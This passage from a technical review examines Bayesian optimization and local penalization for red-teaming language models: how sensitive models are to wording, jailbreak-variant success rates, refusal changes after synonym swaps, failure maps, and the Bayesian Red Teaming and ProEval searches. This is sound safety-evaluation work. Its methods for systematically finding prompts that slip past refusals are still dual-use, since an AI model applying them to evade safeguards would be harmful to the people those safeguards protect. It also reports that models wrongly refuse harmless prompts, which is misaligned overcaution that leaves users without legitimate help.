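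### How much wording matters

Sampling and judging can't explain every jump. In older measurements, wording had very large effects on accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

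Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this comes from rigid scoring, which marks correct answers wrong when their format is unexpected. They tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 with conventional scoring and 0.005 with a judge model.

Stable averages can still hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators checked answers to 300 of the questions, and for 73% of those questions the answer was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect. The other 27% matter more for a penalizer, which works with individual prompts, because at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The models always picked the most probable token, so random sampling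 probably explains little of these changes.

Refusals are similarly uneven. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse and replaced one influential word with a synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. The models answered each prompt ten times, which limited the role of chance. If each replacement moved a prompt by 0.05 in embedding space, the average slopes would be up to 5.6 for the influential word and 0.4 for the unimportant one. Most rewordings should have smaller effects, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately looked for influential words.

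Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested 25 variants of each of about 65 prompts that two older OpenAI models had refused. The models refused about 95% of all variants, but 28% of the prompts for one model and 32% for the other had at least one variant that got a partial or full answer. If failures had been equally likely for every variant, around 70% of the prompts would have had at least one. The failures were instead concentrated in a minority of prompts, and the models refused every variant of the rest.

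The effect of a rewording also depends on the target model. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reworded an introduction stating that a request came from a lawyer. Llama refused 11 times out of 200 with one wording and 12 with the other, while Apertus's refusals rose from 34 to 57. An estimate of L from one model may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Averaging over paraphrases

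If the wording causes the jump, more samples of the same prompt won't remove it. A team could instead score a prompt by its average over K paraphrases:

F(x) = (f(x₁) + … + f(x_K)) / K

Suppose two prompts 0.05 apart each have 20 paraphrases and share 16 of them. Their averages can then differ by at most 4/20 = 0.2, which limits the slope between them to 4 instead of 20. Running each paraphrase once takes 20 queries per probe and also averages out some of the randomness in the responses.

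However, the average hides narrow failures. A prompt that fails in only one of its 20 wordings scores 0.05, well below most thresholds. That may be acceptable in a search for broad weaknesses, as long as the team keeps the individual results. Using the worst score among the paraphrases would preserve the narrow failure but could bring back the jump.

*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) gives several ways to decide which prompts are neighbors, including the number of edited tokens and the distance between paraphrase embeddings. Its aim is to find prompts that work reliably on ordinary tasks, so it isn't evidence that averaging helps a red team spread its probes.

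### Comparing the text itself

A string kernel measures how much text two prompts share, so it doesn't need an embedding. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, describes a simple version that counts shared substrings of a fixed length. *BOSS* (2020) uses one that also counts matching characters with gaps between them and adjusts for string length.

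A ten-word prompt has nine pairs of neighboring words. If no word occurs twice, replacing a word in the middle changes two of those pairs, so a kernel that counts shared pairs gives a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. A complete rewording with no pairs in common has a similarity of 0, even if it means exactly the same thing. A surrogate with this kernel therefore doesn't use the result for one prompt to predict the result for such a paraphrase, which avoids errors when the two behave differently but loses useful information when they behave alike.

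The string kernel doesn't solve the problem that Zhang and colleagues measured either, because the similarity is 0.78 whether or not the new word is influential. String kernels help biologists compare DNA and protein sequences, and they have also helped with text classification, but neither use shows that they predict a model's failures better than embeddings do.

### Broad areas or scattered failures

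Local penalization can still be useful if scores vary gradually on a larger scale. Zhu and colleagues measured this for system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. They compared 58 to 96 prompts on each of three tasks and fitted a curve to the differences in accuracy between pairs. In the fitted curve, the correlation between two prompts' accuracies at cosine distance d is

e^(−d/a)

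where a is 0.17 for a task about financial formulas, 0.18 for one about using apps and 0.66 for one about labeling financial terms. At a cosine distance of 0.1, the correlations are 0.56, 0.57 and 0.86. At 0.3 they are 0.18, 0.19 and 0.64. For embeddings of length 1, this curve is the same as a radial basis function kernel with a lengthscale of √a, or about 0.42 for the first two tasks and 0.81 for the third.

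This supports using a Gaussian process on embeddings, but the correlations leave out the fitted curve's constant term, which captures the differences that remain when two prompts are almost identical. That term includes measurement noise and would also include jumps caused by tiny changes in wording. Each accuracy is also an average over 90 or more examples, which smooths out jumps on individual examples.

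Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) tried to map failures directly in *Manifold of Failure*. They placed prompts on a 25 × 25 grid according to two features of how a request is framed, then ran MAP-Elites with 15,000 queries per target model. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and they counted a cell as failing if its highest score was above 0.5.

| Target model | Cells with a prompt | Failing cells | Share failing |
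|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% |

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions. Llama's map is almost one continuous region, while GPT-OSS-20B's is fragmented, with safe cells among the failing ones. GPT-5 Mini has no failing cells, but this depends heavily on the threshold. Its average score was 0.47, so at least 40% of its cells would have counted as failures with a threshold of 0.45.

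The maps are weak evidence about regions because each cell shows only its worst prompt. Llama's map used an average of 38 queries per filled cell. Even if failures were scattered at random across 10% of prompts, 98% of cells would contain at least one after 38 queries. The grid also doesn't separate prompts by topic, so two prompts in the same cell can ask for completely different things and have very different embeddings.

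The share of cells that fail also depends on the search method. With the same number of queries on GPT-OSS-20B, another method filled 395 cells, and only 18.5% of them were failing. To find out whether failures form regions, a team would have to keep all the results and check how often the close neighbors of a failing prompt also fail.

For Llama, Munshi and colleagues estimate L at 6.75. They define distance by either map position or embedding, and don't say which this estimate uses. If it uses map position, a prompt that scores 1 would have a threshold radius of 0.5/6.75 = 0.07, just under the width of two cells. That would keep testers out of the same cell, but not the same large region.

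### Steep in some places and flat in others

A single L for the whole pool fits these findings badly. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1, 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), while none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variations on ordinary tasks and found that prompts with higher average performance were also more stable. This is probably partly because a rate close to 0 or 1 has little room to vary.

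Local Lipschitz constants let the radius be small around borderline requests and large around requests that the model consistently refuses. Alvi and colleagues' results support local constants on numerical test functions, but not yet on text. They estimate the constants from the slope of the predicted mean, which misses a jump if the team has tested only one side of it. A safer version for text would use the largest slope between tested prompts near the probe, after allowing for sampling noise, and a small default radius where there are too few pairs to compare.

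Tree-based surrogates can represent a jump directly. A decision tree divides the inputs into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and predicts one score for each group. One question could be whether a particular word appears, so two nearly identical prompts can get very different predictions. The predicted score is flat within a group and jumps at its edge, so its slope can't be used to estimate L. A team could instead allow only one probe per group in each batch.

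There is little evidence about this approach, and some of it is discouraging. The random forest that Nagaswetha and Pathak tested put every probe in a batch in the same place. With a single tree, a limit of one probe per group would prevent that, but each tree in a forest divides the prompts differently, so the team would first have to decide which division to use.

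## Distance in high-dimensional text embeddings

Even where failure scores change gradually, an exclusion radius is useful only if it covers some prompts and leaves out the rest. Such a radius can be hard to find in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

### How a prompt becomes a point

An embedding model turns a prompt into a fixed number of coordinates, often 768 or more. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. Programs commonly rescale each embedding to length 1, which puts every prompt on the surface of a sphere. The distance between prompts a and b is then

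‖a − b‖ = √(2 − 2 cos(a, b))

where cos is the cosine similarity. The distance runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 2 for opposite ones.

If embeddings pointed in random directions, their cosine similarity would average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√D in D dimensions. For D = 768, this standard deviation is 0.036, so almost all pairs would lie about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The table shows the share of random points that would fall within a given radius of a probe.

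| Dimensions | Within 1.3 | Within 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 54% |
| 20 | 25% | 71% |
| 768 | 0.001% | 99.97% |

In 768 dimensions, an exclusion radius of 1.3 covers almost none of the pool and a radius of 1.5 covers almost all of it, whereas in two dimensions the choice of radius hardly matters. Raising the estimate of L by 15% shrinks the radius from 1.5 to 1.3, so a small error in L could determine whether a penalizer discourages almost the whole pool or almost none of it.

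### Real prompts are not random points

Real text embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) estimated their intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to describe how the points vary. They embedded 10,000 texts from English Wikipedia and compared each text's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors. The more dimensions the points fill, the closer these two distances tend to be. Embeddings with up to 4,096 coordinates had intrinsic dimensions of about 11 to 81.

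Variations on a single text can have even fewer intrinsic dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) used language models to write variations of medical texts and embedded them in 768 dimensions. The intrinsic dimension ranged from 10 to 21 when Mistral 7B wrote the variations and from 4 to 32 for a small Llama model. These figures are rough because, according to *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), estimates depend on the embedding model and different estimation methods aren't directly comparable.

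When points fill m dimensions evenly, the number of points within a small distance r of a probe grows in proportion to rᵐ. Tsukagoshi and Sasano tested gte-Qwen2, which accepts an instruction stating what the embedding is for. Its intrinsic dimension was 10.8 with instructions for clustering and 38.5 with instructions for judging similarity. A radius 10% too large would therefore cover about 2.8 times as many prompts as intended with the clustering instructions and about 39 times as many with the similarity ones.

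The exclusion radius is more reliable for real prompts than for random points, but it can still be badly wrong. Before using a penalizer, a team can compute the distances between the prompts in its pool and count how many prompts a typical radius covers. It could also define the exclusion zone by rank, such as the nearest 1% of the pool, but the inequality that justifies the radius would no longer apply.

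### What many dimensions do to the Gaussian process

A Gaussian process can have a separate lengthscale for each dimension, which lets it learn which dimensions matter. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, use this kind of Gaussian process on sentence embeddings of prompts. But a small set of results can't determine hundreds of lengthscales. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, point out that the lengthscales affect the fit only through the distances between pairs of tested inputs. Ten results give 45 pairs, so with more than 45 dimensions, some changes to the lengthscales don't change the fit.

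With 768 dimensions, this always happens until the team has tested 40 prompts, which give 780 pairs. Many lengthscales can remain very uncertain long after that. The same changes can still alter predictions for untested prompts. For example, if every tested prompt is in English, the team can't learn from the scores how much the language matters, but the prediction for a French prompt depends on it.

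The other problem is distance. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) covers inputs spread over a cube with sides of length 1, where the typical distance between two random points grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. With a radial basis function kernel and a lengthscale of 0.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.14 in 6 dimensions and 0.0003 in 24. In 24 dimensions, Hvarfner and colleagues found that the Gaussian process treated even 5,000 evenly spread points as almost independent. Its predictions return to the average score a short distance from any tested point.

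Most untested prompts then have the same upper confidence bound and the same exclusion radius. The choice of probes therefore depends almost entirely on the penalizers, which spread the probes out regardless of where failures are likely.

Expected improvement has the opposite weakness. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that when the Gaussian process treats all results as independent, expected improvement chooses an input close to the best one so far, if that input's score is above average. If the best score is one standard deviation above the average, the next input must have a correlation of at least 0.54 with the best one, which puts it within 1.1 lengthscales. In red-teaming, testers would therefore probe close to the worst failure they already know about.

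### Why ordinary Gaussian processes can still do well

Hvarfner and colleagues' remedy is to scale the prior for each lengthscale with √D, so that its most likely value rises from 0.5 in 6 dimensions to 5.7 in 768. This keeps the correlation between points a typical distance apart near 0.14. With this one main change, an ordinary Gaussian process with expected improvement ranked first or second on each of five realistic tasks with 124 to 6,392 dimensions.

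This setting doesn't suit embeddings of length 1, because the typical distance between random points on a unit sphere stays near 1.41 however many dimensions there are. With a lengthscale of 5.7, two unrelated prompts would have a correlation of 0.97, and a single result would shift the predictions for the entire pool. By comparison, when extended to that distance, the curves Zhu and colleagues fitted to system prompts give correlations below 0.01 for two tasks and 0.22 for the third.

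*We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the surrogate further by mapping the inputs onto a sphere and using linear regression. This matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,392 dimensions. The kernel is a constant plus a multiple of the cosine similarity, so it would be easy to use on text embeddings. But a linear function has only one peak on a sphere, so the predicted mean can't represent two failure regions with safe prompts between them. A team looking for different failures needs a surrogate that can.

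A single shared lengthscale is a more moderate simplification. Tang and colleagues found that it often worked better than separate lengthscales, even on 100-dimensional test functions whose true lengthscales differed in every dimension. Separate lengthscales did better when those differences were extreme. For a red team with a few dozen results, one lengthscale is the more sensible starting point.

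None of these papers' main experiments searched over text. They looked for a single best value in tasks such as car design, robot control, model tuning and molecules. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) presents evidence that success in around 1,000 dimensions comes from searching near the best points rather than from a surrogate that fits well. Doumont and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. On many tasks, their linear models predicted scores less accurately than a model with a radial basis function kernel at evenly spread points, but about as accurately at points that a search had chosen.

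A search can find the worst input by staying near the best points, but to find many different failures, it needs useful predictions far from the known ones. Success on these tasks doesn't show that an ordinary Gaussian process can provide those predictions.

### Trust regions and fewer dimensions

Trust regions make the search local by design. ROBOT takes its box-shaped trust regions from TuRBO, which can run several local searches at once. Maus and colleagues explain that each search has its own surrogate and that the most promising searches get a larger share of every batch. When a box shrinks below a minimum size, its search restarts. Papenmeier and colleagues note that this can make progress even when the surrogate is uninformative. Two boxes may still end up in the same failure region, so a red team would also want ROBOT's minimum distance. With a prompt pool, the nearest few hundred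 prompts would be a more practical region than a box, because a small box may contain no prompts.

Another option is to use fewer dimensions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only the first few coordinates of each embedding. On classification tasks, including one about toxic comments, gte-Qwen2 lost little accuracy when they kept just 8 of its 3,584 coordinates. Performance on judging sentence similarity fell steadily as they removed coordinates. However, recognizing a toxic comment is a different problem from predicting which prompts will make a particular model misbehave.

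Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, make a similar objection to standard methods of reducing dimensions, which keep the directions in which prompts vary most. Those may not be the directions that affect the score. Their method, ReElicit, shows a language model the tested prompts with their scores and asks for a small set of features that might explain the differences in score, such as how strictly a prompt controls the answer format. The language model then rates each prompt from 0 to 1 on every feature without seeing the scores. ReElicit keeps the set of features that best predicts held-out scores, fits a Gaussian process to it, and revises the features after each batch.

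ReElicit had the best overall results of five methods across ten tasks, with 30 tests per task in batches of five. This is direct evidence that a Gaussian process can work on text represented by only a few well-chosen dimensions. However, Lin and colleagues were improving the accuracy of a small Llama model, averaged over at least 250 questions, so their scores were probably much smoother than the failure scores of single prompts.

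They also limit how much score can be lost to imperfect features. Suppose every prompt's features are within a distance η of ideal ones, and scores have a Lipschitz constant L in the space of ideal features. Then the prompt that looks best under the best available approximation scores at most 2Lη below the true best. With L = 2 and η = 0.1, that limit is 0.4, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is therefore weak when scores change steeply, even if the features are good.

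### Turning a point back into a prompt

If the acquisition function covers the whole embedding space, its highest point will usually not be the embedding of any prompt, so the program has to look for a text whose embedding is close to that point. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes real embeddings as lying on a surface within the larger space, and shows that adding random noise pushes them off it.

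*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) defines this task as finding the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target point. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) describes one system that does this, vec2text. One neural network first guesses the text. A second network then compares the guess's embedding with the target and rewrites the guess, repeating this until the similarity stops improving.

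The final text may still be some distance from the chosen point. If the team records the score at that point, the surrogate is fitted to a score at the wrong location. *Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes this mismatch for molecules and corrects it by adjusting the stored point until it decodes to the molecule that was tested. A simpler solution for text is to embed the decoded prompt and record the score there. The team should also center the penalizers on the decoded prompts, because two well-separated points may decode to prompts that are much closer together.

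Two different points can decode to the same prompt. *PRESTO* (Chu, Lee and Kim, 2025) used soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that replace words in a model's input. An open-weight model turned 10,000 soft prompts into only about 6,500 different instructions, and more than 1,000 of the soft prompts produced the same instruction. If a team picked five of the 10,000 at random, there would be about an 8% chance that at least two gave that instruction. A penalizer that measures distances between soft prompts could miss this duplication.

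Chu and colleagues use these duplicates as extra data. After testing an instruction once, they assign its score to every soft prompt that produces it, which gave them about 14 times as much scored data for the same number of queries. A local penalizer could similarly drop to zero for every soft prompt that produces an instruction already in the batch.

### Prompt pool or latent space

Some methods train their own decoder. A variational autoencoder learns to turn items into points in a latent space and to turn those points back into items. A search of the latent space could therefore propose prompts that aren't on any list. Moss, Ober and Diethe (2025), in *Return of the Latent Space COWBOYS*, explain why such searches often go wrong:

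- The autoencoder learns to reproduce items, so items with similar scores need not be close together.
- The decoder involves chance, so one point can produce several different items with different scores.
- Some regions decode to unrealistic items.
- The useful region may be very thin. In a latent space with 128 dimensions, 95% of a sample of molecules lay in a shell only 0.06 thick, and a search over a box can't target that shell.

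*HiBBO* (2025) notes that an autoencoder can have a low reconstruction error and still distort the distances between items, which makes the surrogate overestimate or underestimate how closely their scores are related. Decoded prompts may also need repairs. *LatentPrompt* (2025) reports that some lacked the placeholder for the user's text, so a language model had to adjust them. Such repairs can move a prompt farther from the point that the search chose.

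A prompt pool avoids decoding, and the team has to embed each prompt only once, but the search can't find failures triggered by prompts outside the pool. Lee and colleagues' experiments suggest that this can be a serious limitation. They tested BlenderBot-3B, an old chatbot, with a pool of a million machine-written prompts and a budget of 20,000 queries. Choosing only from the pool produced offensive responses to 10.3% of the queries. A version that could also replace a few words in the pool's prompts reached 39.1%.

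Edited prompts are still text, so they need embedding but no decoding. Similarly, Moss and colleagues fit the Gaussian process surrogate to the molecules themselves and use the autoencoder only to generate candidates, favoring those that the surrogate predicts will beat the best score so far. A red team could have a language model write new candidates each round, add them to the pool, and use local penalization to choose among them. Moss and colleagues tested their method on molecules rather than text, but this arrangement looks more practical for red-teaming than searching a latent space. Its main weakness is that the language model may keep writing variations on the same few ideas.

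### Similar prompts, different failures

Even a perfectly measured distance can separate the wrong prompts. Suppose a target model tends to miscount by one when it has to include both ends of a range, and also invents prices that it doesn't know. Consider three harmless questions:

- **Fence:** How many posts does a straight 30-meter fence need if they stand 3 meters apart?
- **Museum:** An exhibition runs from March 3 through March 12. How many days is that?
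- **Price:** What do the posts for a 30-meter fence cost in Oslo today?

The model answers 10 posts instead of 11 to the fence question, and 9 days instead of 10 to the museum question. Both errors have the same cause, but an embedding would probably place the questions far apart because their topics differ. The error on the price question has a different cause, but that question is probably close to the fence question. If the fence question is the first probe in a batch, the penalizer makes the price question less likely to be chosen, even though it would reveal a new failure. It barely affects the museum question, which would only repeat the miscount.

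A prompt's text can also be a weak guide to whether it causes a failure. Lee and colleagues compared the offensiveness of each prompt with that of the chatbot's response. Across four pools, the correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, so a straight-line fit would explain only 6% to 21% of the variation in failure scores.

### Other ways to measure distance

A team can compute a topic-based distance for any prompt before testing, which is an advantage. The team could also instruct the embedding model to represent the skill that a question requires, which might make the distance better reflect the cause of failure. Tsukagoshi and Sasano show that instructions change the geometry of the embeddings considerably, but they did not test an instruction of this kind.

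A distance based on the target model's responses reflects the error more directly than a distance between prompts. Comparing the response texts may not be enough, since an answer about fence posts and an answer about days can contain the same error but have little else in common. A judge's description of the error might work better, because "left out one endpoint" fits both. But an untested prompt has no response, so the team can't use this distance to spread out a batch. It is more useful for sorting the results afterward and counting the different failures.

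Scores from earlier models are available in advance. In this invented example, 1 means that an earlier model failed on the question.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Museum | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Price | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Treating each row as a point puts the fence and museum questions at distance 0 and the price question at distance 2 from both, which matches the causes. However, this requires running the whole pool on every earlier model, and a newly written prompt has no position until those models have answered it. Five pass-or-fail scores also allow only 32 different rows, so a pool of 10,000 prompts would average more than 300 prompts per row. Many prompts would share a row just because they are equally difficult. If a weakness is new, the prompts that expose it may all have a row of zeros,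 like every easy question in the pool.

A team can also learn a distance from the target model's own scores. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) trains a language model's embeddings together with a Gaussian process, so that distances reflect the scores. This worked better than fixed embeddings across 19 chemistry problems. ReElicit's way of choosing features has a similar effect. The risk for a red team is that an embedding trained only to predict scores can place all failures close together, whatever their causes. The fence question and the price question, for example, both score 1. Such an embedding helps a team find more failures but not more kinds of failure.

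Changing the distance also changes L. If the penalizer uses earlier models' scores while the surrogate uses embeddings, the slope of the predicted mean no longer gives the right L. There may be no valid L for prompts with identical rows of scores, just as for prompts that share an embedding. A fixed minimum distance like ROBOT's avoids this problem because it doesn't use L.

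## Red-teaming studies that use a Gaussian process

No published study appears to have used local penalization to red-team a language model. The closest evidence comes from three systems that use a Gaussian process to search for failures but keep their probes apart in other ways. Only Lee and colleagues' system chooses probes in batches.

### Ten prompts at a time

Lee and colleagues call their method Bayesian Red Teaming. A classifier gives each response a failure score from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as a failure. The method first tries 50 random prompts from a pool and then repeats four steps:

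1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far and compute an acquisition value for every untested prompt.
2. Keep the 200 prompts with the highest values, and put the best one in the batch.
3. Add nine more of the 200, each time taking the prompt that gives the batch the largest determinant, which favors uncertain prompts that are unlike one another.
4. Send all ten to the target model and score the responses.

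The acquisition function is expected improvement, applied to an adjusted score:

f(x) − w · BLEU(x)

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, is high when a prompt shares many words and pairs of neighboring words with the failures found so far. The weight w sets the size of the penalty for this overlap. Unlike the original local penalizer, this penalty lasts for the whole search, and only failures add to it.

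Lee and colleagues also cap the best score so far at 0 when they compute expected improvement. Suppose the worst failure scored 0.9, and the surrogate predicts 0.5 for an unrelated prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both prompts have the same word overlap, ordinary expected improvement is only 0.002, because the new prompt is unlikely to beat 0.9. With the cap, it is 0.50. The cap therefore helps a search for many failures, because one severe failure no longer reduces the expected improvement of milder ones to almost zero.

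The shortlist is a weaker part of the design. It keeps unpromising prompts out of the batch, but it also limits how far the batch can spread. If the top 200 prompts in a pool of a million are all rewordings of one question, every prompt in the batch will be a rewording of it too. Local penalization would search the whole pool again after each choice.

The table adds two simpler methods and Self-BLEU, a measure of variety, to the earlier BlenderBot-3B results. Those results came from 20,000 queries and a pool written by the Bloom language model. Self-BLEU averages the overlap between each failing prompt and the others in random groups of 100, so a lower value means more varied wording.

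| Method | Queries that failed | Self-BLEU of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 0.8% | 51.6 |
| Most offensive prompts | 7.8% | 51.9 |
| Bayesian Red Teaming, pool only | 10.3% | 50.8 |
| Bayesian Red Teaming, edited prompts | 39.1% | 48.6 |

The search of the pool found about 13 times as many failures as random selection, but sending the prompts that a classifier rated most offensive achieved most of that gain. This sorting beat the Gaussian process on three of the four other pools in the comparison. The gap was largest on a pool written by another model, OPT-66B, where sorting reached 41.5% and the Gaussian process 11.4%. When Lee and colleagues added the offensiveness rating as one more input alongside the embedding's hundreds of general-purpose coordinates, the Gaussian process reached 52.5% on that pool and matched or beat sorting on all five.

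On the smaller pools, the search nearly ran out of failures. One pool of everyday conversations has 63,000 prompts. In a random sample, 2.8% failed, which suggests the pool has about 1,760 failures, and the search found about 1,400. No batch rule could have added much, because the budget covered almost a third of the pool.

### Whether the batch rule helped

The small changes in Self-BLEU are partly a result of the design. Lee and colleagues set the search's Self-BLEU target 0.1 below the value for a competing method. After each batch, the search raises w by 1% if the failures overlap more than the target allows, and lowers it if they are more than one point below the target. Random selection scored 51.6, so the pool version leaves w unchanged between 50.5 and 51.5, and it finished at 50.8. The version with edited prompts finished at 48.6, inside its band of 48.5 to 49.5. The search therefore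 met its targets, but these results don't measure how much variety it could have found. On the OPT-66B pool, it also met stricter targets of 43 and 40.

More failures did not always come with more variety. Against a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, edited prompts raised the failure rate from 10.7% to 64.2%, but Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts are less varied, also rose from 40.2 to 41.4.

No experiment tested the batch rule alone. Lee and colleagues compared settings of w, but they never replaced the determinant with the ten highest acquisition values, or the batch with a single prompt. They used batches to save computing time. The rule probably mattered little in their setting anyway, since 20,000 queries in batches of ten allow almost 2,000 rounds of feedback. If one batch is ten copies of the same idea, nine queries are wasted and the next round can use different prompts. A human team with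 100 probes in five rounds of 20 would waste 19 probes if it made the same mistake in one round.

### Uncertain questions and neglected topics

ProEval, the testing system from Huang and colleagues, chooses one input at a time. Its basic version searches a fixed pool with this acquisition function:

α(x) = σ²(x) if μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise

The rule picks the most uncertain input among those that could plausibly fail, and a larger β lets more inputs qualify. In the earlier examples, probe A has a predicted score of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and probe W has a predicted score of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0, only A qualifies. With β = 1, W just qualifies, since 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the rule picks it over A because its variance is 0.04 and A's is 0.01.

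Once an input qualifies, its predicted severity no longer matters, so the rule does not favor a region of severe failures over a region of moderate ones. A team could also build batches with this rule by updating σ after each choice, but Huang and colleagues did not test that.

Two further versions write new questions instead of choosing from the pool. The first gives another model, Gemini 3 Pro, the pool questions that the rule ranks highest and asks it to write a harder question with the same features. The new questions tend to copy the subject of the examples, so examples about counting apples lead to more problems about counting apples. The second version therefore also gives Gemini a topic and asks it to apply the same pattern of failure to that topic.

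A bandit algorithm chooses the topic. (The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays among machines with unknown odds.) The algorithm, UCB1, gives each topic the value

share of tests that failed + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of tests so far and n the number in that topic. Suppose that after 50 tests, one topic has 8 failures in 20 tests and another has 1 failure in 5. The first gets 0.40 + 0.63 = 1.03 and the second 0.20 + 1.25 = 1.45, so the second topic comes next although it has failed half as often. In a search of only 100 tests, the second term stays large, and the tests spread fairly evenly over the topics almost regardless of the results.

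Like an acquisition function, this formula would send every parallel tester to the same topic. A team can avoid that by adding 1 to n as soon as it assigns a tester, without waiting for the result.

Huang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, with 100 questions per run. One set of questions imitates StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions with hidden reasoning steps, and the other imitates GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math. Topic entropy, explained below, is 100% when the questions are spread evenly over the topics. These results use embeddings without further training.

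| Method | StrategyQA: failures | Topic entropy | GSM8K: failures | Topic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, random | 17.3% | 68.4% | 7.0% | 67.1% |
| Pool, level-set rule | 48.0% | 71.9% | 30.0% | 75.8% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 99.3% | 7.3% | 99.6% |
| New questions, random examples | 22.3% | 99.5% | 6.3% | 99.0% |
| New questions, examples from the rule | 40.3% | 95.2% | 27.7% | 96.2% |
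| New questions, examples from the rule plus topics | 26.0% | 99.0% | 31.3% | 98.8% |

The best evidence that the Gaussian process helps comes from the two rows that differ only in how the system picks the examples. Picking the examples with the rule instead of at random raised the failure rate from 22.3% to 40.3% on one set and from 6.3% to 27.7% on the other.

The bandit added much less. Topic entropy was already 95% or 96% without it, so there was little left to gain. Adding topics lowered the failure rate on the StrategyQA questions from 40.3% to 26.0% and raised it slightly on the math questions.

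With topics, the search even found fewer StrategyQA failures than a generator with no guidance, 26.0% against 30.3%. This may be chance. Huang and colleagues report ten runs, but every average in their results ends in .0, .3 or .7, which is what three runs would produce. With 300 questions per method, a gap of four points is not unusual. The result is also an exception, because topic guidance always beat unguided generation in their tests with four other target models and five other generators, usually by a factor of about three. With GPT-5 as the target, the failure rates on StrategyQA questions were 17.2% with topic guidance and 5.1% without it.

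Huang and colleagues also tried a surrogate designed for pass-or-fail scores instead of the usual Gaussian one. They used it to estimate a model's overall failure rate from 1% of the questions. Its estimates were off by 0.165 on StrategyQA and 0.052 on SVAMP, another set of math problems. The Gaussian version with trained embeddings, probably the fairest comparison, was off by 0.022 and 0.017. The researchers suspect that the approximations needed for a pass-or-fail surrogate cancel out its advantages, and they say it needs more work before anyone can draw firm conclusions. They didn't test how well it finds failures. A surrogate can estimate the average poorly and still rank the questions correctly, so a pass-or-fail surrogate might still be better for red-teaming.

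### Failures that may not be real

Both systems rely on automatic judgments, so a search for high failure scores can favor inputs that the judge wrongly scores as failures. To check this, Lee and colleagues had people rate 500 conversations from each of three methods. With Bayesian Red Teaming, the classifier flagged 224 conversations, and the raters agreed on 131 of them (58%). For two competing methods that generate prompts with a language model, agreement was 38% and 28%. Bayesian Red Teaming therefore did not exploit the classifier's mistakes more than its competitors did, but about two in five of its reported failures were still doubtful. The raters also flagged 55 conversations that the classifier had passed.

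In ProEval, the model that writes a question also supplies the reference answer. The four researchers solved 80 of the generated questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 8 incorrectly. On 5 of those 8, the target model gave the same wrong answer, which would be scored as correct. Huang and colleagues conclude that the true failure rate is higher than the one they report.

However, some of the math failures that they print as examples are little evidence of a flaw in the target model, because the questions have no valid answer. One asks for the age of a man called Quinton, but one of its conditions makes him 25.5 and the other about 13.3. Another describes a quiz in which a player must have given 11.25 correct answers.

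Huang and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods remain fair because all the methods use the same generator. That holds only if every method produces impossible questions equally often. The guided versions ask for harder questions based on hard examples, which may produce more impossible ones. The instruction can't be the whole explanation, since with random examples it led to only 6.3% failures in math, but the hard examples could still contribute. Impossible questions can turn up in any topic, so they could raise both the failure rate and the diversity score.

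### Failures cut off from the rest

A high failure rate can also hide that a search has missed isolated failures. Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025) studied this in *AutoODD* with two image-recognition systems, which have the advantage that testers can list every possible input.

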